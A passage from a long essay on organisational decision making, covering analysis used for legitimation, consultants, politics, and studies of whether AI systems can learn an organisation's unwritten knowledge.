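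Inertia and prior choice are different obstacles for AI. An AI agent that could set up the mailing list, send the letters and record the replies would remove much of the work that followed a new trial, though someone with authority would still have to make that work a priority. The agent would not overcome a manager's existing preference for option B.

### Decisions without a moment

Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, argue that often nobody can identify the moment when a decision was made. This makes it hard to say what came before the decision. They take a decision to mean a commitment to action, and say that researchers usually start from the action, such as the purchase of a computer, and assume that someone must have committed to it at an identifiable moment. They quote a General Motors executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision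 is made in General Motors." The executive explained that at meetings somebody would usually summarise the position that was developing, and the others would nod or state their terms.

Langley and colleagues also retell a story about another large car maker, whose top managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Perhaps nobody had, and someone may simply have made a clay model of a speculative design. Someone else may have seen its engineering implications, and thousands of small choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising may have followed until the company had a new car.

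In their example, a company announces that it will build a new factory, and the minutes of a board meeting record the decision. But the owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, when she visited the site. If her staff spent those six months comparing sites, a researcher who relied on the minutes would count the analysis as coming before the decision, while one who interviewed the owner would count it as coming after.

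It can also be unclear what people have committed to. Langley and colleagues note that managers might see the factory as a small question of where to build, or as a commitment to expand into a new market. Similarly, the sales director might have settled on having one sales office but not on which of the two to keep or how many staff would move. Analysis could then still decide quite a lot, even though nobody had analysed whether to have one office.

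The objection partly applies to Nutt's count. He asked executives to name a decision and dropped cases where the participants couldn't agree on the steps, so his sample leans towards decisions with a clear owner and sequence. Langley and colleagues suspect that research in general favours bureaucratic organisations because they require people to commit themselves formally before they act. In *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, Nutt and Wilson (2010) accept some of the criticism, agreeing that treating a decision as an instant choice between known alternatives misses how people discovered the problem and searched for answers. Nutt's method of recording steps captures some of this discovery and search, and a ready-made idea at the start of a process is easier to identify than the exact moment when everyone accepted it.

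The objection has little force against the study of American cities, because DellaVigna and colleagues asked which letter a city was sending, not when it had decided anything. It also doesn't affect the case of the financial institution, where somebody told an analyst what to conclude while the evaluation was still going on.

### Why there is no general percentage

Nutt's data suggest that a preferred option existed before the analysis in about a third to nearly two-thirds of the decisions that executives would name to a researcher. The lower figure counts only ready-made ideas. The upper figure also includes cases in which managers studied a problem and took up the first remedy they found, which is a looser meaning of "settled". The true figure for ready-made ideas could be higher than 37 percent if managers described their decisions as more orderly than they were, as those in Tingling's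 study did. The share that was actually settled could be lower, because some managers who started with an idea would have given it up if shown a better one.

Nobody has a comparable range for how often people shape analysis to fit a decision already made. The known cases show that it happens and that the people involved have good reason to hide it from an interviewer. The studies also don't count how often no analysis could have changed the outcome, but they give reasons to doubt that this is generally true. Managers abandoned many of the ideas they had imposed, and American cities followed the evidence when they had a routine for using it.

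It is hard to measure how often decisions are settled in advance, partly because nobody has a complete list of an organisation's decisions from which to draw a fair sample. Starbuck claims that organisations solve problems in only a very small percentage of their activities, and much more often act first and then find a problem to justify the action. But he doesn't count cases, and his activities include a factory producing goods on a Tuesday morning and a firm holding its annual picnic, which few people would call decisions. Counting such activities would make almost everything look settled in advance. Nutt leaves them out and gets a much lower figure.

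Decisions also differ in importance. Suppose the furniture company makes 200 purchases a year by comparing prices, and in the same year its director merges two offices, which she had decided to do before any analysis. Less than one percent of these decisions were settled before the analysis, but the merger may matter more to staff and customers than all the purchases together.

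## What analysis is for when it does not decide

If the furniture company's sales director has already decided to merge her two offices, she could save money by not ordering a report. Some managers in her position order one anyway, and the financial institution whose analysts kept recommending the wrong system ordered three. They must want the analysis for some purpose other than making the decision.

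In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March noted that organisations gather more information than they use and still ask for more. According to Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, a blog post about their paper, people who wanted information only to choose well would gather it before deciding, use whatever was relevant, and finish with what they had before requesting more. People in organisations often collect supporting facts after the decision instead, ignore relevant ones and, in Feldman and March's words, "ask for reports and do not read them".

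Part of the reason information goes unused is that nobody can read everything, and much of it turns out to be irrelevant. The people who gather it are also rarely the people who use it, so an IT department has little reason to stop supplying sales reports that nobody opens.

Hindsight gives managers another reason to collect too much information. A manager knows that many of her decisions will look wrong later, when everyone can see which risk mattered. If a merger drives customers away, the board will ask whether she looked into that risk, so she has a reason to study a dozen possible outcomes even though most of the studies will prove unnecessary. Companies also collect information to spot problems. They log working hours, for example, and need the log only when something goes wrong. A company that checks a hundred invoices and finds no fraud hasn't wasted its time, so unused information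 is weak evidence that anyone collected it for show.

Feldman and March argued that people gather information to support positions they already hold, and that their opponents do the same, producing "a contest in (mostly unreliable) information". They also thought information had become a symbol of competence. Modern organisations prize rational choice, so a thick file suggests that a manager knows how to decide properly, whether or not she used it.

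In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan made a broader version of this argument, about whole organisations. They held that many organisations adopt formal structures because society considers those structures rational, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. These organisations may then loosen the connection between the official structure and the daily work. For example, a company could have an elaborate procedure for approving investments but decide the important ones informally.

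### What a manager gets from a report

Analysis can still help the sales director persuade others after she has made up her mind. The head of finance may not care that she is tired of running two offices, but he will probably care about a table of rents. She may also want the board to think she is competent. Attaching a financial model makes her proposal look more careful, even if the board doesn't read the proposal or the model.

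People who dislike a plan can use analysis to delay it. *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, a 1995 article by Ann Langley in MIT Sloan Management Review, opens with the businessman Ross Perot's complaint that a General Motors manager who saw a snake would hire a consultant on snakes, set up a committee to discuss it for a couple of years, and most likely do nothing. The southern manager could cause a similar delay by asking for a customer survey. Refusing him would make the director look reckless, and by the time the results arrive the company may have renewed the lease on his office.

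A report also spreads the blame. If the merger fails after three departments and an outside adviser have signed off on it, the board can't easily single out the director.

She may also want to check a choice she already favours. Suppose one in 20 of the plans she favours has a hidden flaw that would cost £1 million, and a report would reveal the flaw half the time. Each report is then worth £25,000 to the company on average, because one in 40 prevents a £1 million loss. The other 39 change nothing, so an outsider might conclude that she orders them for show. If she would go ahead even when a report revealed a flaw, the reports would be worth nothing as a check.

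*In search of rationality* (Langley 1989, included in Johnson, Langley and colleagues 2007) examines why people in three organisations used formal analysis. Langley sorted the purposes into four groups: information, communication, direction and control, and symbolism. The purpose an analysis served was related to who asked for it, who carried it out and who received it.

The same ten pages on the merger could therefore serve any of the four purposes. If the director wants to know what the leases cost, she is using the report for information. If the southern manager writes it and sends it upwards to change her mind, he is using it to communicate. If she makes him write the plan for closing his own office, she is probably exercising control, because he has to start thinking about how to close it. And if she attaches the report to a proposal that the board has already agreed to, its purpose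 is largely symbolic.

Langley concluded that analysis and politics in organisations are bound up with each other, whereas earlier writers often assumed that people choose between them. In *Formal analysis and strategic decision making* (1991), she went further, suggesting that a greater need for social interaction may cause a greater need for formal analysis. In a note to the 1995 article, she added that conflict and uncertainty seemed to make people produce more analysis, sometimes with limited effect on the decision. She acknowledged that others thought formal analysis suited situations with little conflict. Both could be right, because people may produce the most analysis when they disagree about what they want, even though it may settle the most when they agree.

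Three organisations can't show how common each purpose is elsewhere. Cabantous and Gond (2011), in *Rational Decision-Making as Performative Praxis*, warn that researchers concentrate on the symbolic role of decision tools and underestimate their practical role. People build ideas about rational choice into software, training courses and consulting services, and these shape what managers do. If the furniture company's standard spreadsheet has a row for rent and none for customers lost, the director will probably discuss rent, even if she filled in the spreadsheet only to please the board.

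### Consultants as a test case

Management consulting is a good place to study analysis that doesn't decide, because clients pay a lot for the advice and critics have long accused consultants of endorsing decisions managers have already made. This is legitimation, the use of analysis or outside experts to make a choice acceptable to others, whether or not they influenced the choice. Until recently the evidence was mostly anecdotal, since consulting firms keep their client lists private.

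Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, got around the secrecy by using Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023, in which firms must report their annual sales to each business customer, apart from very small amounts. They identified every Belgian firm that had paid any of the ten largest specialist strategy consultancies. They left out the big accounting firms, whose consulting they couldn't separate from audit and tax work. Of about 287,000 firms, 918 had been clients, or roughly one in 300.

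They then looked for firms that had begun a major engagement, defined as spending at least €50,000 on these consultancies in a year and at least three times the firm's average over the previous three years. This gave them 296 firms to follow from four years before the engagement to four years after. In the first year, these firms spent on average about €600,000 more than before, or about 3 percent of their payroll. Most stopped buying within a year.

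It is hard to know what would have happened without the consultants. For comparison, Bijnens and colleagues used firms in the same broad sector that never hired any of the ten. They weighted these firms so that their combined results had moved in parallel with the clients' over the four years before the engagement. They used any gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the effect.

| Outcome, averaged over the year of the engagement and the next four | Estimated change |
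|---|---|
| Value added per worker | up 3.6% |
| Revenue per worker | up 5.8% |
| Average wage | up 2.7% |
| Employment | down 2.4%, not statistically significant |
| Revenue | up 1.3%, not statistically significant |
| Dismissals | small increase |

Value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from others. The 3.6 percent estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 7 percent. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital and materials, rose by only 0.6 percent, indistinguishable from zero. The number of sites didn't fall, and the firms came to rely less on temporary agency workers.

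Bijnens and colleagues also asked experts what consultants do. Of those who answered, 64 percent of academics and 52 percent of consultants agreed that consultants usually help managers push through tough decisions they already want to make, by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy. About half of the academics and 79 percent of the consultants agreed that consulting makes firms more productive and helps them grow. The groups disagreed most about whether consultants are usually there to cut costs and shift money from workers to managers and shareholders, which 45 percent of academics and 10 percent of consultants believed.

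The tax data fit poorly with that last belief. Wages rose, workers' share of the firm's income didn't fall, and profit margins didn't rise. Bijnens and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that consulting makes firms more productive.

But this evidence counts much less strongly against legitimation. The Belgian study describes legitimation as a way managers might take steps they otherwise wouldn't have taken. Suppose the sales director has wanted to merge the offices for years, but the southern manager has blocked it. A consultancy endorses the merger, the board approves it, and the company sells as much as before with slightly fewer people. Value added per worker and dismissals both rise, as in the Belgian data, although the idea was the director's. One consultant in the survey said that clients use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to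 stakeholders". That could be quite valuable to a firm where good ideas get blocked.

Consultants may also change nothing, and the estimate may reflect which firms hire them. A firm that is about to restructure may hire consultants as part of the process and would have become more productive without them. Matching firms on their past can't remove this problem, because two firms with identical histories can have different plans. Princeton SPIA's *A First Look at the Value of Consultants* (2025) also cautions that nobody assigned consultants to firms at random.

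Some of the evidence suggests that advice matters for its content. Dismissals rose less than the academics had predicted, which fits badly with the idea that consultants mainly provide cover for layoffs. Bijnens and colleagues also cite randomised trials in which productivity rose by 17 percent in Indian manufacturing plants and by about 27 percent in Mexican firms. Researchers rather than managers decided which firms got consultants, so legitimation is a less likely explanation for those gains. However, the firms were very different from large Belgian companies, and many probably had more basic problems to fix.

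None of this shows what happened in any particular engagement. A tax record contains a seller, a buyer and a total for the year, but not the question the client asked, what its managers wanted beforehand, what the consultants recommended, or whether anybody followed the advice. An average gain of 3.6 percent could mean that every client gained 3.6 percent, or that a third of them gained almost 11 percent and the rest gained nothing. The gains do seem to have been larger among clients that were smaller and less productive to begin with. Separating advice from legitimation would again require a record of what managers preferred beforehand.

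### Whether politics spoils decisions

Decisions may suffer if people use analysis as a weapon in disputes. Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, followed 52 decisions in 24 companies to see whether success depended on how systematically managers gathered and used information and how much political behaviour there was. After allowing for how favourable conditions were and how well the companies carried the decisions out, they found that the process was related to success. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that politics does harm.

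A larger British study suggests that the harm from politics depends on who is on the team making the decision. *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making* (Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2019) covers 117 strategic decisions, one from each of 117 firms with between 50 and 500 employees. Nearly half concerned marketing, such as the launch of a new product, and the rest were mostly reorganisations and acquisitions. In each firm, one senior manager described how the team had made the decision, including how political the process had been, and another rated the decision's quality, so that one person's mood could not affect both answers.

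More politics went with worse decisions on average, but the relationship was much weaker in top teams that shared power, and weaker still in those that worked closely together. Shepherd and colleagues calculated that the harm stopped being statistically detectable at a score of 2.95 out of 4 for shared power and 4.55 out of 7 for close teamwork. They hadn't expected to find that agreement within a team about the firm's goals made no significant difference.

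They think trust explains the pattern. In a close team, people who hear that a colleague has been lobbying are less likely to retaliate or withhold information. When one person holds most of the power, lobbying that person can be enough to get a poor option chosen. At the furniture company, the southern manager's phone call to the head of finance would matter less if four other people had a real say and could ask what the two had discussed.

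The study's estimate of the average harm may be too high. Both managers in each firm had helped make the decision and knew how it turned out, and people may remember a failure as more political than a success. The estimate for close or power-sharing teams may be too low, since 117 decisions may be too few to detect a small effect. Only about 2 percent of the nearly 6,000 firms that Shepherd and colleagues approached took part, and politics could work differently in the rest.

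*The case for behavioral strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010) reports a survey of managers about 1,048 major decisions, including acquisitions, new products and large investments. The managers rated how far they had followed 17 practices. Eight concerned the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model. The other nine concerned the process, such as discussing the main uncertainties, hearing views that contradicted the senior leader's, and choosing participants by skill rather than rank. In the best-known figure from this debate, process explained six times as much of the variation in outcomes as analysis did.

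The survey came from McKinsey, which sells help with making decisions. Sibony was a director there, and Lovallo advised the firm. The executives surveyed rated their own decisions, and people whose company did well tend to remember the process as good. Lovallo and Sibony tried to reduce this bias by asking about results last, but that helps only a little because the executives already knew how things had gone.

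Their other result makes the factor of six look less dramatic. Among the 673 decisions with data on financial returns, those in the top quarter for process earned 6.9 percentage points more than those in the bottom quarter, and the equivalent gap for analysis was 5.3 points. Almost no decision with a very strong process rested on very poor analysis. Lovallo and Sibony's explanation is that a good process exposes bad analysis, whereas people can ignore good analysis.

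Their example is WebTV, a start-up whose executives were arguing about whether to make their own hardware. According to an investor, the argument became much easier once everyone saw that it came from their earlier careers. Executives from software were afraid of building hardware, and those from hardware were afraid of handing control to contractors. They outsourced production but set up a backup line in Mexico, which they needed when the contractors failed to deliver in time for Christmas. Another cost comparison might not have produced that plan, because nobody had yet said what they were worried about.

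### When analysis becomes cheap

Faster analysis changes little when something else was delaying the decision. But making reports easier to produce affects each of their uses differently, and some uses may disappear.

Of the purposes analysis serves when it does not decide, showing competence is the most exposed to automation. Suppose a careful manager needs two days to write a convincing business case, a careless one needs ten, and approval is worth five days' work to each. Only the careful manager will write one, so the board can take the report as a sign of care. If an AI system lets both managers write one in an hour, both will, and the board can no longer tell from a polished report who is careful. The board will probably look instead for things that still take effort or put something at risk, such as a visit to customers or the name of someone who will answer for the numbers. A careful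 manager's report might still stand out if it contained facts the system couldn't have known.

Delay also becomes harder to justify. The southern manager could delay by asking for a customer survey partly because everyone accepted that surveys take months. If a system can analyse the existing sales records by the afternoon, he needs a different reason to wait, though he can still ask for further analyses.

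If automation makes analysis quicker to write, people may produce more of it to persuade each other. Langley found that conflict led people to produce more analysis at a time when each document took somebody days or weeks. If six people with a stake in the merger each send the director 40 pages, she has 240 pages to read, all written to persuade her. Feldman and March's advice to treat such material with suspicion would apply even more strongly. She could have a system summarise it, but then everybody would have a reason to write in ways that influence the summary.

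Cheap analysis could improve decisions without changing anyone's standing when people use it to check a choice they already favour. In the earlier example, a report was worth £25,000 on average as a check, so the director wouldn't order one for that reason alone at £30,000, but she would at £300. She could also ask a system for the strongest case against the merger before mentioning the idea to anyone, while she could still drop it without embarrassment. This helps only if she is willing to change her mind.

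Cost has also kept many people from commissioning their own analysis. The typical Belgian client spent around €300,000 a year on strategy consultants, and clients were much larger than other firms. The median client had about 90 employees, while the median firm that never hired these consultancies had two or three. If the benefits of consulting come from its content, small firms may gain a good deal from AI systems that can do similar analysis, especially as the less productive Belgian clients seem to have gained most. But if clients benefit because a respected name ends an argument, an AI system's report may not help. One piece of evidence will be whether large firms keep paying consultants once a similar report costs almost nothing.

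The same applies inside a company. The northern and southern staff could never have paid for a study of the merger, and the director chose which questions her analyst would answer. With an AI system, the southern staff could build their own model in an evening and show, for instance, that the savings disappear if one customer in ten leaves. The director would then have to explain why her figures differ. But to build the model, the staff would need the rent and salary data, which the director controls.

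They would also need someone to listen. In a chapter of Rousseau's *Oxford Handbook of Evidence-Based Management*, Gerard Hodgkinson, one of Shepherd's co-authors, describes the case of David Nutt, a professor who chaired the British government's advisory council on drugs. (He is not the Paul Nutt who counted business decisions.) The council recommended moving ecstasy to a less serious legal class, but the government did not. Nutt said that the scientists had "won the intellectual argument, but we obviously didn't win the decision". In October 2009, the day after he published a paper criticising the government's approach, newspapers reported that the home secretary had dismissed him. At least six other members of the council later resigned.

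The council had good evidence, an official role and the public's attention, and still lost. The southern staff would have only the evidence. Their model would probably have the best chance in a company like the better teams in Shepherd's study, where several people share power and the director can't easily set it aside.

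## Whether AI systems can learn an organisation's unwritten knowledge

The southern staff could build their own model of the merger in an evening, but a model that used the recorded sales figures would probably overrate the northern office, because northern staff count renewed contracts as new sales and the figures don't show this. An AI system might learn this by watching staff or asking them. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly in settings far more repetitive than a merger.

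The experiments bear mainly on two of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge: relational knowledge, which people could put into words but don't, and collective knowledge, which they acquire by living in a group. The experiments all took place in text, so they provide little evidence about somatic knowledge, which people hold in their bodies.

### Inferring experts' methods from what they do

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could describe experts' methods more usefully than the experts could. They used 700 short maths tutoring conversations with primary-school children, each ending with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers had later written their own replies to the same mistakes. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into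 a three-step method: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each person one of four sets of guidance or none, and asked them to reply to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's for the same mistake.

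| Guidance given to the novices | Novices | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three-step account | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from the conversations, in exactly three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Written by the model from the conversations, in as many steps as it liked | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the last set of guidance scored about as well as the experts. Their gap to the experts was significantly smaller than that of every other group, including the one given the experts' own account. The conversations clearly helped, since the guidance the model wrote from general knowledge alone did no better than the experts' account.

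Most of the advantage over the experts' account came from the scores for caring. The second of the model's eight steps told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort. The experts had mentioned encouragement too, but only as one of about ten possible strategies. This looks like relational knowledge, specifically what Collins calls mismatched saliences. The experts could put the advice into words but didn't see that a beginner needed to hear it first.

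No child read the replies, so the experiment can't show whether anybody learned more maths. GPT-4o also scored guidance it had written itself, although another company's model gave similar results. GPT-4o's overall scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (a correlation of 0.71), but its usefulness scores agreed less well (0.54).

Some of what the model found in the conversations was already available in writing. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, its overall scores were about the same whether it used the guidance from the conversations or a page of general tips on correcting students, published by a college in Georgia. The guidance from the conversations scored 0.4 points higher on usefulness, so it probably added something specific to maths. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did not improve with guidance of any kind.

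Each tutoring conversation contained one mistake and one reply, paired with a better reply from an expert. An office has fewer examples this clear. The furniture company's records might show how the head of finance turned down a proposal, but they won't show how a more skilful analyst would have presented it.

### How the habits of good support workers spread

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American seller of business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and an average chat took about 40 minutes. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some 1,600 of them an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early language model. It read the chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the workers could use, change or ignore.

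The developers trained the assistant on past chats, labelled by whether and how quickly the worker solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. This let the assistant pick up habits that are hard to state as rules, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer.

Workers with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The gain was 36 percent for the fifth of workers with the weakest records and not significant for the top fifth. New workers who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

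Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret this as skilled workers' practices spreading to the rest. If the assistant had only saved typing, the best workers should have gained as well. The chats of the weakest and strongest workers also became more alike once they had the assistant. Their similarity in meaning rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weaker workers changed their wording more.

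The assistant sometimes broke down, which made it possible to see whether workers had learned anything from it. During these breakdowns, workers who had used it for a few months and followed its suggestions closely still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had mostly ignored it showed no such improvement. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are rough.

Some of what the assistant spread was not tacit knowledge. Its links led to company documents, which are codified, and it also improved the workers' English, especially in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence from wording only suggestive, because customers' questions may also have changed. Managers chose who got the assistant first rather than assigning it at random, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

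A larger randomised experiment supports part of their account. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Alibaba randomly gave some of its support workers an assistant for chats about refunds, returns and deliveries. The assistant shortened chats and raised customer ratings, most of all for workers who had been rated poorly before. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as without it. The assistant seems to have improved how workers talked to customers more than how well they solved problems, perhaps because Alibaba's procedures were already fairly standard.

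When the top fifth of Alibaba's workers used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers came back for further help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among the best workers. Ni and colleagues found signs that the decline at Alibaba came from how workers divided their time. Workers there handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. So the decline may not mean that these workers knew something the assistant didn't.

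Much of what spread in both companies was probably relational. For instance, top workers at the software company ask more questions before they suggest a fix. A manager could have told newcomers to do this, but according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers often just told workers that their chats were taking too long.

The assistant saved the most time, about 14 percent, on moderately rare problems, where its training data included enough chats for it to help but an individual worker had handled few. It made no suggestions on topics with too little training data. A system that learned in this way would therefore be of little help with a one-off event such as the merger.

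### An AI system that asks around

An AI system could learn an unrecorded fact by finding someone who knows it. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an AI agent that interviews employees to work out what a table of company data means. It starts near the bottom of the organisation chart. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, critiques the result, and decides whether to continue or try someone else. If an employee mentions a colleague who might know more, the agent interviews that colleague next.

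Zuin and colleagues tested the agent only in simulated companies of 20, 75 and 200 people, with a language model playing every employee. One employee began by knowing everything about the table, and the facts then spread through the company like an infection that becomes less contagious over time. In 864 runs, the agent achieved what they call full-knowledge recall 94.9 percent of the time.

That figure means only that the agent's final description mentioned every column of the table, and the agent had the column names from the start. Another model rated the content of the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5, giving them 4.37 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence.

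In the 200-person companies, the agent contacted people about 36 times in an average run, and reached the one employee who knew everything in only 14 percent of runs. It could often write a faithful description without that employee by combining what others had picked up. A real company could use the same method to find out about the northern office's renewals, since several people there must know about them.

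But the simulation left out most of what makes unwritten knowledge hard to collect. Zuin and colleagues wrote each employee's share of the facts into the instructions for the model playing that employee. All the knowledge was therefore relational, and every employee could put it into words when asked. The instructions also covered the employee's job, personality and contacts, but the paper describes no reason for anyone to mislead the agent. Zuin and colleagues were starting a trial with real staff at Kunumi, the company where they work. They report early signs of better documentation there but give no figures.

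### Judgement with and without a score

Professional judgement is harder for AI systems to learn than how to answer customers, because cases vary more and good answers are harder to recognise. Two 2026 tests of judgement in AI research gave nearly opposite results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It set eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, and the model used the result to choose the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same AI system writing the code, and compared the models with the best expert on each task.

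The main measure is the time on the chip an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time a model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. On this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

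The experts still had some advantages. The strongest began by measuring how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but the experts' solutions didn't either.

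Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to judge research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then chose 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal much higher than the other. They estimate that a second researcher would prefer the same proposal as the first 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the first researcher's preference 60 percent of the time, and the other models were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

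Feedback explains much of the contrast. In TasteVal, a model sees how well each solution scored before it chooses the next experiment, and it can keep trying until time runs out. In TASTE, it reads two proposals once and predicts which one a particular researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the projects, so no result could show that the model was right and the researcher wrong.

In four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the practice data and didn't tell the models how solutions would be scored. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts the model was competing with had worked with the score. The models often made up for the missing score by building their own practice tests. They never had to decide which problem was worth working on, which an office analyst often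 has to do.

The low scores on TASTE don't show that models can't acquire collective knowledge, because the researchers had little shared standard for a model to learn. Judging a proposal resembles the way Collins's physicists dismissed a paper because their field no longer took its argument seriously. But before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Transcripts show that some had misread a proposal. More often, they had different expectations about which techniques would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

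Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were told that this mattered little. Engineers may be able to fix this weakness. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

Baig and colleagues also tried giving the models examples of researchers' earlier preferences. This helped some models, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such shortcuts are a poor way to judge research, and Baig and colleagues regard them as flawed. In an office, however, knowing one person's taste could be quite valuable. An analyst who knows that the head of finance distrusts any forecast beyond two years will write a better report for him.

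None of these studies ran the more direct test of collective knowledge that a company's own history would allow. Researchers could give a system five years of a company's messages and meeting records, hold back the last six months, and ask it to predict how colleagues received each proposal in that period. They could then compare its predictions with those of a new employee who had read the same records and of someone who had worked there for ten years. If the system matched the newcomer but not the veteran, that would be some evidence that people learn things by taking part in a group that they don't learn from its records.

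### Where the examples come from

All the systems that learned well had plenty of examples. Support workers produce them automatically because they do their work by chat. Alibaba, for instance, trained its assistant on service chats and order details. Many professionals leave a less complete record of their work. The furniture company's sales director, for example, may have settled the most important points about the merger over lunch.

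Employers can record more, or make fuller use of the records they already have, as Dorsey and Botha propose for Block. Cho and colleagues suggest that companies extract what experts know from their stored support chats and client meeting logs, then use it to train newcomers and instruct AI systems.

Staff also supply examples whenever they correct an AI system's work. A lawyer who rewrites a clause in a draft contract shows the system what a good clause looks like. In *The Paradox of Professional Input*, Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) argue that by correcting AI systems, professionals make the tools more useful today but may hasten the automation of their own expertise. Ganuthula and Balaraman think these corrections mostly transfer relational knowledge. The paper presents no new data, so it can't show how quickly corrections reduce a professional's value.

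In the study of support workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, top performers wrote many of the best examples that the assistant learned from. This made them more valuable to the company, but their pay didn't obviously reflect it. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay, and said it was common to raise the targets if too many people met them. A top worker whose habits spread to everybody else might therefore have to work harder for the same bonus.

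The supply of good examples may also shrink without anyone meaning it to. Like other workers, the best workers increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop inventing solutions, future versions will have fewer to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during the study period, since workers who got later versions gained about as much as those who got earlier ones. They suggest that companies may need to pay people for helping to train models.

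### When staff hide what they know

Research cited in *Hivemind* found that competition between colleagues already leads some people to hide what they know. An AI system that may take over part of a person's job gives that person another reason. People also lose more by sharing a useful trick with a system, because a colleague might pass it on to two people, but a system can give it to everybody the next day.

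If staff simply haven't written something down, the obstacle is technical, and better transcription, more recordings or a stronger model will help. If they are withholding it, the gaps in the record depend on what they want to protect, and a stronger model trained on the same record may just become more confident in false conclusions.

Suppose staff at the furniture company gave the southern manager bad news 400 times, and he reacted badly 100 times. If every conversation is recorded, a system can learn that he reacts badly a quarter of the time. But if he knows about the recording, he might move 80 of the 100 difficult conversations to the car park, where they go unrecorded. The system would then have records of 320 conversations, 20 of which went badly, and would estimate that he takes bad news well 94 percent of the time. It might detect other traces, such as a proposal that everybody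 welcomed on Monday and nobody mentioned again, but he could learn to hide some of those too.

Withholding knowledge is a form of organisational politics, because it influences decisions through control of information. The company has to handle it like any other dispute between people with different interests. It could promise not to use recordings to choose whom to dismiss, or let staff decide which conversations the system may read. It could also pay staff for what they know, or order them to cooperate, though they will then become more careful about what they say.

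Withholding knowledge works best when nobody else has it. Zuin's simulated agent often did well without reaching the best-informed employee, and a real system could do the same if the southern manager's assistant knows most of what he knows about the customers. The manager and the assistant would also each have a reason to talk first, since the company won't pay twice for the same information. Relational knowledge is therefore hard to protect for long when many people share it.

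Collective knowledge is harder to withhold because no single member owns it, but recording can change the behaviour that a system is supposed to learn from. If people in a department know they are being recorded, they may make fewer jokes about the director's pet projects and give politer reasons for rejecting ideas, so the system would learn from behaviour that is more guarded than usual.

Better software can't remove the problem of trust between a company and an employee whose knowledge it wants to buy. Suppose the southern manager's private knowledge of his customers would be worth £30,000 to the company in an AI system. He thinks that handing it over would raise his chance of losing his job by 20 percentage points, and that losing the job would cost him £60,000, so his expected loss is £12,000. Both sides would gain from a deal at £20,000. But if the company pays first, he can hold back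 the best half without anyone knowing. If he hands over the knowledge first, the company has little reason to pay. A contract could protect both of them only if it described what he must hand over, and writing that description would give away much of what he was selling.

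## How well AI systems persuade, negotiate and coordinate

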